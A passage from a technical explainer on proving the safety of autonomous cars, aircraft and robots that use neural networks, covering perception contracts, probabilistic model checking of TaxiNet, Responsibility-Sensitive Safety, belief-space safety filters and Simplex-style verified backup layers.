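√(12 × 27.3) = 18.1 m/s

under the contract. A car that ignored the possible error and drove at 19.0 m/s could hit the obstacle at 5.7 m/s, or about 21 km/h.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract by two conditions. *Correctness* means that the car stays safe for every estimate the contract allows. This is easy to prove for the stopping car if the controller divides each reading by 1.1 and brakes fully unless the result is greater than the stopping distance, v²/12. Full braking then always starts before the true distance falls below the stopping distance, so the earlier barrier-function proof still applies. The car may brake earlier than necessary. At 15 m/s, it starts to brake between 18.75 and 22.9 metres from the obstacle, depending on the error.

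The other condition, *conformance*, means that the real network's estimates stay within the contract in all the permitted conditions. A network verifier can't check this because, as Mitra and colleagues point out, the contract compares the estimate with the true distance, which is not an input to the network. Engineers have to compare the two on recorded or simulated drives for which they know the true distance. Conformance is therefore an empirical finding, even when the correctness proof is flawless.

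An undetected pedestrian breaks this contract altogether. If someone stands 20 metres ahead, the contract allows any estimate from 18 to 22 metres, but a missed detection gives the controller no estimate, so it may carry on as if the road were empty. At 15 m/s, the car must start braking within 1.25 metres, or less than a tenth of a second, to stop before reaching the person.

The engineers could rewrite the contract to allow for misses. If it permitted "no object" at any distance, a pedestrian could be anywhere when the reading was empty, and the only safe speed would be zero. If it permitted misses only beyond 40 metres, the controller could allow 21.9 m/s on an empty reading, and the correctness proof would work again. But conformance would then require that the network never miss a pedestrian within 40 metres, and to test that, somebody has to decide who counts as a pedestrian. So the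 specification gap reappears in the labelling of the test images. If the tests take place in a simulator, its designers decide what counts as a pedestrian when they choose which figures to include.

Contracts work better when the thing to be measured is always there, like a runway or a lane. Instead of a flat 10 percent limit, researchers have also used decision trees and other flexible forms that allow larger errors where these do no harm. An early study of lane keeping had three state variables. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, handled two flight systems with six and twelve state variables, an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. They constructed contracts that identify the positions and conditions in which the aircraft can land safely, and found that a low sun might make the landing unsafe.

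Engineers can use this method to determine an operational design domain. They start with a wide range of conditions, build a contract from data and check both requirements. If either fails, they remove some conditions and try again. Sun angle suits this procedure well because an aircraft can calculate it from the time and its position. A smear on the lens is much harder to detect in flight, even if engineers include it as a condition.

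### Counting the network's mistakes

A contract treats every permitted error as equally possible. Engineers can instead estimate how often each error occurs and calculate the probability of an accident. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a colour image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it points. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of its direction.

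They divided the position into five ranges and the heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and counted its answers in *confusion matrices*, one for each. This is the matrix for the heading.

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

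These percentages replace the camera and the network in the model. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but points to the right. In the model, TaxiNet places it on the line with probability 0.842 and mistakes its heading for left with probability 0.107. After those two estimates, the controller steers further right, which in this coarse model takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. The probability of this sequence in a single time step is

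0.842 × 0.107 ≈ 0.09.

A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up all such sequences. It took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and the time doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples of what the aircraft will meet and that conditions won't change. When they added confidence intervals, the program couldn't get beyond four time steps in two hours.

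In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much the choice of images matters. They split the same kind of data into bright and dark images, and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the line within 40 time steps, given at least a 90 percent probability that it started centred and straight.

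| Light | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One model from all images together | 30.7% |

The last row describes a taxiway where the light changes at random from moment to moment. Its figure is ten times too high for a sunny day and far too low for a dark one. Someone with only that figure would not know that the light was the problem.

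Separate models solve this for lighting because someone identified lighting as a relevant condition. Watson and colleagues rely on an expert to list the relevant conditions and supply images for each. They also have a rule for cases where nobody knows the order in which the conditions will occur. If the probability of an error in each stretch is at most ε under every condition, then the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, provided each stretch leaves the aircraft in a suitable state for the next. With ε = 1 percent and 50 stretches, the bound is 39 percent.

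Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried to improve the system by checking each image before using the estimate. The check looks for patterns of neuron values that had accompanied large errors in earlier tests. About 82 percent of the images passed, and on those the accuracy for heading rose from 70 to 76 percent. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. If the images were independent, the chance of that would be about three in a hundred million. But successive images of a taxiway in the same glare are not independent, so a real aircraft would probably abort more often.

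### Working out which mistakes matter

An engineer without trustworthy error rates can assume that the network might output anything and calculate which outputs would be dangerous. A follow-up paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), analysed the taxiing system without the camera and TaxiNet. A program worked backward from the error states and removed every estimate that could lead to one. The remaining estimates define the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding requirement on the network that still keeps the aircraft safe.

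For example, suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and points more than about 12 degrees to the right. With three ranges each for position and heading, TaxiNet has nine possible answers. Three of them are safe: the correct one, one with the correct position but a straight heading, and one with the correct heading but a position near the centre. The controller steers left after any of the three, so the two wrong answers are harmless. An ordinary accuracy score would count them as errors, so it is a poor measure of safety here.

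The assumptions can also be surprisingly small. A model of the controller and aircraft with 99 states led to an assumption with seven. In the finest version, a model with 92,709 states led to an assumption with 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds. Boeing used the requirements to help decide what the network should do, but nobody has proved that TaxiNet meets them. As with a contract, engineers can only test it on images for which they know the aircraft's true position.

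Knowing which perception errors matter also helps testers. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that first finds the situations where an error could cause a crash, then searches for images that make the network err in those situations. It has found failures in simulated driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters, but a search that finds no failures doesn't prove the system is safe.

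### Putting the camera into the proof

All these methods leave the camera out of the proof. Some researchers have tried to include it by modeling its geometry. For an ideal pinhole camera, simple equations give the position of each runway corner in the image. For a drone that lands by camera, researchers turned these equations into a small neural network and attached it to the front of the network that controls the drone. A verifier can then treat the two as one network whose input is the drone's position. Each runway needs its own camera network.

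A more general version describes the scene as triangles, as a computer game does. Many nearby camera positions produce exactly the same pixels, so a program can group them and follow each group through the control loop. Researchers verified a vehicle on synthetic roads with up to 800 triangle edges, enough for a few dozen plain boxes. The largest scene took about an hour, although a later method that handles ranges of images is much faster. These proofs hold if the world consists of the listed triangles and the camera is ideal, so they don't cover rain, glare or sensor noise.

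A neural network can learn to imitate camera images even when nobody has equations for what affects them, such as rain on a windscreen. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. They trained a generative network on 10,000 flight simulator images to produce similar ones. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers between −1 and 1 that account for other variation, such as which part of a painted dash is in view. They then fed its output into the controller's network. The combined network has four inputs, few enough for existing verifiers to handle.

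Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator can produce. They had to simplify the images greatly to do this. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the changes. The original images were 200 by 360 pixels in colour (216,000 numbers), while the verified controller takes 8 by 16 greyscale pixels (128 numbers). The first generator was also too complicated to verify, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate it. The proof therefore applies to the smaller network's images, which approximate those of the first generator. That generator imitates a simulator, which only approximates a real runway.

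Katz and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness and offer a way to measure it. For each training image, they compute the distance to the closest image the generator can produce. Small distances mean the generator covers the training images well. They don't measure how well it covers situations missing from the training set, such as another aircraft on the runway. The training images also came from a single 200-metre stretch. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), a study of the same taxiing task, found that an aircraft's success depended heavily on where along the runway it started. A proof for one stretch of runway may therefore well not hold for the next. The study also found that most of the failures added by the vision system occurred near the runway's edges, and that they were not symmetrical between left and right.

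### Using a contract on the road

The car can't check its contract while driving, so it can't brake as soon as the network breaks it. To check whether a reading of 30 metres is within 10 percent of the true distance, the car would need to know the true distance, which is what it uses the network to estimate.

A second sensor can reveal only some errors. Suppose the camera's reading implies a distance between 27.3 and 33.3 metres, and a radar with its own contract implies one between 23 and 25 metres. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one contract is broken, and the car can slow down. If the ranges overlap, both sensors may still be wrong in the same direction.

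The taxiing study tried a monitor that uses only the network's estimates. In effect, it works out where the aircraft must be from its known starting point and the commands that each estimate triggers. It then blocks any estimate that would be dangerous there. This keeps the modelled aircraft safe, but the probability that the monitor has to block an estimate approaches 100 percent as the journey gets longer. A real aircraft would also drift away from the calculated position.

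Miao and colleagues reverse the contract: they work out which true states are possible for a given reading, rather than which readings are possible for a given true state. For the stopping car, a reading of 30 metres gives a range of possible true distances from 27.3 to 33.3 metres. Their method passes the most dangerous state in the range, here 27.3 metres, to the controller as if it were the measurement. They prove that the car stays safe if the range always contains the true state.

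The proof also assumes that a command that is safe in a more dangerous state is safe in a less dangerous one. This is plausible for braking, since a car that can stop within 27.3 metres can stop within 33.3. It is harder to justify for steering, because if the car might be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge takes it toward the other.

They tested the method on simulated cars that follow another vehicle along a lane, using one network to detect the vehicle and another to detect the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies and left its lane or crashed in the other 45, which had varying amounts of rain and fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73 percent), and those journeys took an average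 of 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues trained another network on about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states to estimate the range of possible states for each reading. The network gives a slightly different answer each time it runs on the same reading, and the spread of those answers is the range. On test data, the range contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, so the proof's main condition failed for about one reading in eleven. They attribute all 12 remaining failures to readings whose range missed the true state. However, the correction worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering controller and in only six of 15 with another, although the perception networks and the weather were the same. A correction tested with one controller may therefore do much worse with another.

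### Whether any of this is a guarantee

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods don't achieve provable guarantees for safety-critical systems that use machine learning. They doubt that a network on a real-world task can be free of errors, as carefully written conventional software may be, because people find failures too easily. Verifiers can't handle the largest networks, and test coverage, such as the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, is only weakly related to the number of faults found. They consider an absolute guarantee infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain.

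Their alternative is a statistical guarantee of the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε and δ are small. They would run a monitor alongside the network. It records the network's internal values for past decisions, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. If a new image falls in a box of good decisions, the monitor accepts the network's answer, and if it falls in a box of bad ones, the monitor rejects it. The past decisions in a box provide a bound on the error rate there. A second calculation estimates how often future images will fall in any box at all. The difficulty is to reject few images and still keep the error rate low.

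Such a guarantee needs a lot of data. If a box contains 300 past decisions, all correct, engineers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 future decisions in that box will be wrong. A car that makes ten decisions a second could then still make up to 360 wrong ones an hour. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million correct decisions per box. Bensalem and colleagues also leave combining their two calculations for future work, so their alternative was still only a plan in 2023. That alternative depends on representative images as much as a contract does.

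Their criticism is right about the complete car, because a proof that depends on conformance can't be more certain than the tests of conformance. But it is a less convincing reason to give up on contracts. Companies such as Waymo retrain their networks regularly, and Mitra and colleagues regard the transfer of proofs from one version to the next as an open problem. A contract solves part of that problem. The correctness proof for the stopping car depends on the 10 percent limit and not on the network itself, so it still holds after any retraining. The engineers only have to test again whether the new network stays within 10 percent and still detects everyone within 40 metres.

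## Can a proof cover what people nearby will do?

Even perfect camera data on everyone's position would not show where those people will be two seconds later. The obstacle in the stopping-car proof stays still, but people move toward goals that no sensor can measure, such as catching a bus on the other side of the road. They also react to the machine, so a pedestrian's next step depends partly on what the car is doing. And they sometimes break the rules, as the woman in San Francisco did when she crossed against the signal. Any proof about traffic therefore has to assume some limit on what people will do. If that limit allows for nearly everything they might do, the machine is almost unable to move, but a tighter limit leaves out things that people really do.

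### Assuming the worst

The most cautious limit allows anything a person could physically do. A car at 13 m/s (47 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 13/6 ≈ 2.2 seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian who may move at 2 m/s in any direction could reach any point within 4.3 metres, and people on a pavement are usually closer to the traffic than that.

Suppose the car must always be able to stop before anyone could reach it. A pedestrian one metre away, moving at 2 m/s, could reach it in half a second. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop in that time only if it is driving at 3 m/s (11 km/h) or less. It would have to drive this slowly past every occupied pavement in the city.

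*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a motorway with other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If the others close in, the car cannot prevent a collision, even by slowing to a crawl. Cars are surrounded like this on every busy road with several lanes, so a car that had to avoid the situation could not use those roads.

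### The freezing robot

Roboticists ran into the same difficulty with much slower machines. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a crowd becomes so complicated that the planning program rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though people walk through the same crowd without trouble.

Robots can freeze in crowds partly because uncertainty grows with time. The robot predicts a region where each person might be, and these regions spread and soon cover all the free floor. Better predictions would shrink the regions, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that this isn't enough. Even a robot that knew everyone's future path exactly could freeze in front of people walking shoulder to shoulder, because their paths leave no gap. A gap opens only if the robot keeps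 moving forward and the people make room.

Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, gives an early version of the calculation. The program multiplies the probability of a path for the robot by the probability of a path for the person, and then, for each moment, by

1 − exp(−d²/2γ),

where d is the distance between them at that moment and γ sets how much room they normally leave. If 2γ is 1 m², for example, this factor is 0.09 at 30 centimetres, 0.63 at one metre and 0.98 at two metres. Pairs of paths that nearly touch become very improbable, so the most probable pair may be one in which both sides swerve a little. The robot takes the first step of its path in that pair, then repeats the calculation.

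Trautman tested several planners in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours. The best cooperative planner did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely, at densities of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Too much caution can be dangerous, because a robot that doesn't account for people's cooperation makes abrupt evasive movements. In one run, a robot hit a wall while avoiding people.

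But the cooperative planner loses the worst-case guarantee because it relies on people making room, and someone looking at a phone may not. Trautman notes that a planner that overestimates cooperation becomes too aggressive. That may be an acceptable risk for a small robot in a cafeteria, but a car at 47 km/h can't safely test whether a pedestrian will step back.

### Assuming reasonable behaviour

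Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who wrote their paper at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose something between these extremes. They write down what road users may reasonably expect of each other and prove that a car is safe if those expectations hold. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), is an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It has five informal rules:

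1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the vehicle in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone else fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something blocks your view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The first rule leads to a formula for following distance. Suppose the front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at the highest rate the model allows, B. The rear car, at speed v_r, needs ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case it is still accelerating at a during that time, and it then brakes at a rate b. The gap must be at least the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

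d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the result is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

The distance depends heavily on the braking assumptions.

| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's hardest braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12.8 |
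| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 4 | no limit | 65.4 |

If the rear car assumes no limit on how hard the front car can brake, it has to treat the front car as already stopped. Traffic would hardly flow, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values for such limits.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the stopping car with a digital controller. While the gap is large enough, the car may drive freely. When the gap is too small, the car must brake at b or more after its response time, and the formula ensures that it stops behind the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a version of this proof for cars in one lane, checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

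Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. It compares only the final positions, but the cars can collide before they stop. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car, perhaps a loaded lorry, brakes at only 4 m/s². The formula requires no gap. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres during its response time and another 1.1 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder, so the theorem was correct but didn't cover this case. Koopman, Osyk and Weast give a formula that covers it.

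The other problem they raise is harder to fix. The rear car can't know how hard the car ahead can brake, or how well its own tyres will grip over the next 50 metres. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculate that the required gap is 1.4 metres if the rear car has excellent grip and the front car has little, but 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car can brake at more than 1 g. People would not accept a 700-metre gap on a dry summer day.

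They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry motorway" and "possible ice on a hill", each with its own limits and proof. This shifts the uncertainty to whether the car has picked the right domain. Weast worked for Intel, which was using RSS in its test cars and supported the research, so this fix comes partly from supporters of RSS.

### Pedestrians and blame

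The assumptions about pedestrians in RSS are much milder than those in the worst-case calculation. For someone standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking rates of 2 m/s². She could cover 25 centimetres and reach 1 m/s in that time, and would need another 25 centimetres to stop. The car therefore has to stay at least 50 centimetres away from her, instead of 4.3 metres. The difference comes from assuming that she, too, will try to avoid a collision.

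Where cars have priority, the assumption is stronger. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light to cross, the car may assume that she will stay there and drive at normal speed. If she steps out far enough ahead, the car must brake. That distance is about 23 metres for a car travelling at 13 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s², with the same response time and acceleration as before. If she steps out 15 metres ahead, a car that used its full response time could hit her at 35 km/h. Under the fifth rule, the car must swerve if it can do so without causing another crash, but otherwise it is not responsible under RSS.

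The RSS rules are meant to guarantee that there are no collisions if everyone follows them, and that a car that followed them is not to blame if someone else breaks them. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the rules to contracts, in which each road user must behave responsibly and may rely on others to do the same. He warns that expecting zero accidents is unrealistic, since human drivers in particular may not comply.

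Koopman objects to making blame the standard. In *The AV Blame Game* (2022), he argues that assigning blame does not make roads safer and is usually a way to avoid fixing a problem. His *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* adds that "no fatal crashes" and "no at-fault fatal crashes" are very different claims. *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* discusses a Waymo car that hit a child. Koopman doubts there that the public will have much sympathy for a company that blames the child or a parent.

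Mobileye answers that nobody can promise more on a shared road. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, argues that the industry needs standards for fault as well as for safety. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* also acknowledges that a car programmed to follow the letter of the law may still pose a high risk.

A theorem has to put some behaviour outside its assumptions, and "not at fault" is a reasonable minimum for a car's design. But it is a poor measure of how safe a fleet is, because it leaves out crashes where the car was not at fault, such as when a child runs into the road without looking. A city that wants fewer injured children has to count those crashes too.

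The fourth rule requires care where visibility is limited, but how much care depends on what the car assumes. Koopman and colleagues write that there would be "gridlock 24 hours a day" if cars assumed that a child was about to run out from behind every parked vehicle. They suggest adjusting the assumption to the situation. A child is unlikely to run out at midnight, more likely when other children are nearby, and very likely just after a ball has rolled into the street. Careful people drive this way, but the car's safety then depends on a probability that someone has to estimate.

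Turning the rules into complete proofs is also difficult. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises the original model for not stating its rules in formal logic, so that nobody can derive their consequences. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) includes a theorem that whoever follows the policy is not responsible for an accident, and notes that once the model includes reaction delays, the period in which blame is assessed may start at different times for two cars. Hasuo notes that every kind of driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, and there are a great many scenarios. RSS also takes the positions of other road users as given. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the first rule guarantees nothing if the perception software misses the car ahead.

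### Learned predictions

Fixed assumptions treat all pedestrians in the same place alike, whether they are running for a bus or reading a menu. A trained network can predict more accurately where each person will go by using their recent movements and surroundings. The planner can then prove that its path avoids the predicted region, which is usually much smaller than the worst-case circle.

Such a proof covers only people who stay inside the region. If a region contains the person's actual path 95 percent of the time, about ten of the 200 people a car passes in a day will leave theirs. Most will do so harmlessly, but the proof doesn't apply to any of them. In Tempe, the software repeatedly predicted that the woman would stand still or travel along a lane, so even a proof that the car avoided her predicted path would not have protected her.

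*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* proposes a partial remedy in which the robot keeps checking how well its model has predicted a person's recent movements. If the person does something unexpected, the robot lowers its confidence in the model and widens the region where it predicts the person could be. This helps once a person has moved unexpectedly, but the first such movement may itself lead to a collision.

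People's reactions add another source of error. Developers train the network on recordings of people near human drivers or near an earlier version of the car. People respond differently when the new car behaves differently, so the car causes a distribution shift. Suppose that pedestrians in the recordings usually waited because the cars did not slow down. A cautious car that slows down may prompt pedestrians to cross, and the recordings contain few examples of that.

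### Inferring intent while driving

A robot can also make plans that assume it will learn more about a person during an encounter. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, tries to verify such a robot. It uses a *safety filter*, which passes on the controller's command if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. Hu and four colleagues introduced the *belief-space* version in 2023. Its state includes the positions and speeds of the car and the person, and the car's current beliefs about what the person is and wants.

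In Hu's example, a car meets someone crossing a road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and may be heading for any of nine points. The pedestrian can move at about 2 m/s and the Segway rider at about 8 m/s. A car travelling at 13 m/s needs 2.2 seconds to stop, and in that time the pedestrian could move 4.3 metres and the Segway rider 17 metres.

The car uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that someone is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. If it starts with even odds and sees two movements, each four times as likely from a pedestrian as from a Segway rider, the odds become 16 to 1 in favor of a pedestrian, and the probability of a Segway rider falls to 6 percent. The filter ignores either type when its probability falls below 20 percent, so from then on it prepares only for the worst a pedestrian could do.

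Because the filter plans with future beliefs as well as current ones, it can take into account what it will learn before it has to brake. This requires a state with 18 variables: five for the car, two for the person's position and eleven for the beliefs. No grid method can handle that many, so Hu trained a neural network to approximate the solution. As a result, the filter's safety is no longer proved.

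Hu ran 1,000 simulated encounters in which another network, trained to cause a failure, controlled the person. A run counted as unsafe if the car hit the person or left the road.

| Filter | Safe runs | Task completed within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| With beliefs | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Without beliefs | 77.7% | 37.6% |

The filter without beliefs often failed to finish, much like a freezing robot. It wasn't safer either, although in theory it should have been, because it prepares for every possible movement. It was also a neural approximation, and evidently not a good enough one. The simulated person learned to deceive the car by moving in ways that kept the car's beliefs close to even.

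Earlier work had shown that an exact belief-space filter is safe if the person's actions always stay within the range the car has inferred. Hu considers that too much to assume and uses *conformal prediction*, which here means turning a count of failures in random simulations into a bound. If k of N runs are unsafe, the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

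where the sum runs from i = 0 to k and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were ε.

With a slightly stricter filter setting, 438 of 20,000 runs were unsafe. For β = 0.00001, this certifies a safety rate of 97.34 percent. The car misjudged the person's possible actions in only 475 runs, but 338 of those were unsafe, compared with about 0.5 percent of the other 19,525.

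Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting state, whether the car's inference would remain correct, and repeated the test using only the states the classifier accepted. Of 20,000 runs, 107 were unsafe, which certifies a safety rate of 99.21 percent. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67 percent of states. Making the original filter more cautious everywhere could achieve the same certified rate, but it would reject many more encounters.

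Much of the improvement comes from declining the difficult cases, which something else must then handle. Hu suggests a more conservative filter or, in assisted driving, returning control to the human. Returning control looks weak after the Tempe crash, because the driver would have to take over at the start of the encounters that the car is least able to interpret.

The 99.21 percent is a statistical bound for ten-second encounters with one simulated opponent that tries to get hit. Few pedestrians do this, so the figure is not a forecast of crashes. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than the trained opponent did. That is plausible if they differ only in aggression, but a confused or drunk pedestrian might do things the opponent never tried. The method also assumes that the filter's interventions do not change the distribution of encounters. The simulations include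 the opponent's reactions to the car, but real people may react differently, and Hu acknowledges that the guarantee may then no longer hold.

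## Can a simple verified layer keep an unverified controller safe?

Hu's filter belongs to a family of designs in which engineers verify only a small layer between the learned controller and the motors. This layer can overrule any command. If the proof holds for every command the controller could send, it doesn't matter how large the network is or how often its developers retrain it. The layer can then supervise a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters as easily as a person with a joystick.

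In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can prove nothing about a fast one. They run the fast program first, under a time limit, and let it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. A simple check then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the items, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

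Engineers can't check a steering command against a single correct angle, because nobody can define one. Sha therefore requires only that the command leave the machine in a state from which a simple, trusted controller could still recover.

### Switching to a backup

The *Simplex architecture* applies this idea with a high-performance controller that runs the machine most of the time, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup before the machine gets into a state that the backup can't handle. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is complex software that Boeing wrote for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

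For the stopping car, the backup is full braking. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Under the rule for digital controllers, a network may drive freely at 15 m/s as long as the obstacle is at least 21.0 metres away. If the obstacle is closer, the monitor switches to full braking.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. In one, a network with 769 parameters balanced a pole on a rotating arm. When someone pushed the pole, the network made the swing worse, and the monitor switched to a conventional controller that steadied it. The network regained control only once the pole was well inside the recoverable region, which kept the system from switching rapidly between controllers. The longest delay in 10,000 measurements was 3.976 milliseconds, just under the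 4-millisecond control cycle.

The other system was a small rover in a corridor. The monitor and the backup used only distances from a lidar and had no learned components. As an obstacle got closer, the backup capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover until a person allowed it to go on. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within one lidar cycle (100 milliseconds). In an ordinary run, the monitor never had to stop it.

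The experimenters set the rover's safety distances by trial because the floor was slippery, so the layer was tested but not proved safe. They kept the side distances short because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres across. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled this limit. The rover weaved from side to side and the backup slowed it several times, but it reached the end without a collision. That is encouraging, but the attack had removed the assumption that justified the short side distances.

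*Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) describes monitors that compute a vehicle's reachable set while it moves, instead of relying on fixed zones. The calculation uses only the vehicle's equations of motion and its current behaviour, not the network. It must finish on time, so the program produces a coarse answer first and refines it if time allows. Johnson's group has applied this to an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, including after a thruster failed.

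### Correcting a command

With Simplex, either the network drives or the backup does. A safety filter can make smaller corrections. For the stopping car at 15 m/s and 30 metres from the obstacle, the barrier function h is 11.25 metres, and with k = 1 per second the ceiling on acceleration is

a ≤ b × (k × h/v − 1) = 6 × (11.25/15 − 1) = −1.5 m/s².

The filter passes on the network's acceleration command or the ceiling, whichever is lower. If the network outputs +1 m/s² when the ceiling is −1.5 m/s², the car brakes at 1.5 m/s². At 40 metres the ceiling is +2.5 m/s², so the same command goes through unchanged. When a machine has several commands, such as steering and braking, the filter searches for the permitted combination closest to the network's output.

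The constant k determines how early the filter intervenes. With k = 2, the acceleration limit at 30 metres is +3 m/s², so the network can still speed the car up, but the car has to brake harder later. The proof holds for both values, so engineers can choose k for comfort.

Such filters can prevent collisions even when the controller is very bad. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy averaged between 7 and 29 collisions in each of four traffic scenarios without the filter, and none with it. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), a person deliberately steered a robot at tree trunks in a forest, and the filter, which ran 20 times a second, slowed the robot and turned it aside. However, the barrier function in the forest test was a neural network, and Wan, Yue and colleagues point out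 in *No Free Checker* (2026) that such a network still needs separate verification.

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports tests of a filter like the stopping-car one on a full-size truck. The truck was following another vehicle at 16 m/s (58 km/h) when that vehicle braked hard. To make the runs comparable, the experimenters gave the truck's controller a recording of the leading vehicle's motion. The filter had kept the required distance in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the road.

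The cause was a delay in the response of the truck's engine and brakes to commands. At worst, the actual acceleration differed from the commanded acceleration by about 4 m/s². The theorem was correct under its assumption that the truck responds immediately, but all real trucks respond with some delay.

The experimenters then added a margin for errors of up to 4.5 m/s² and tested nine settings three times each. Five settings kept the required distance throughout.

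| Setting | Extra following distance (m) | Smallest margin in the runs (m) | Margin guaranteed by theory (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 25.4 | 22.1 | −40.5 |
| Balanced | 4.7 | 0.35 | −4.4 |
| Too permissive | 2.2 | −1.3 | −3.8 |

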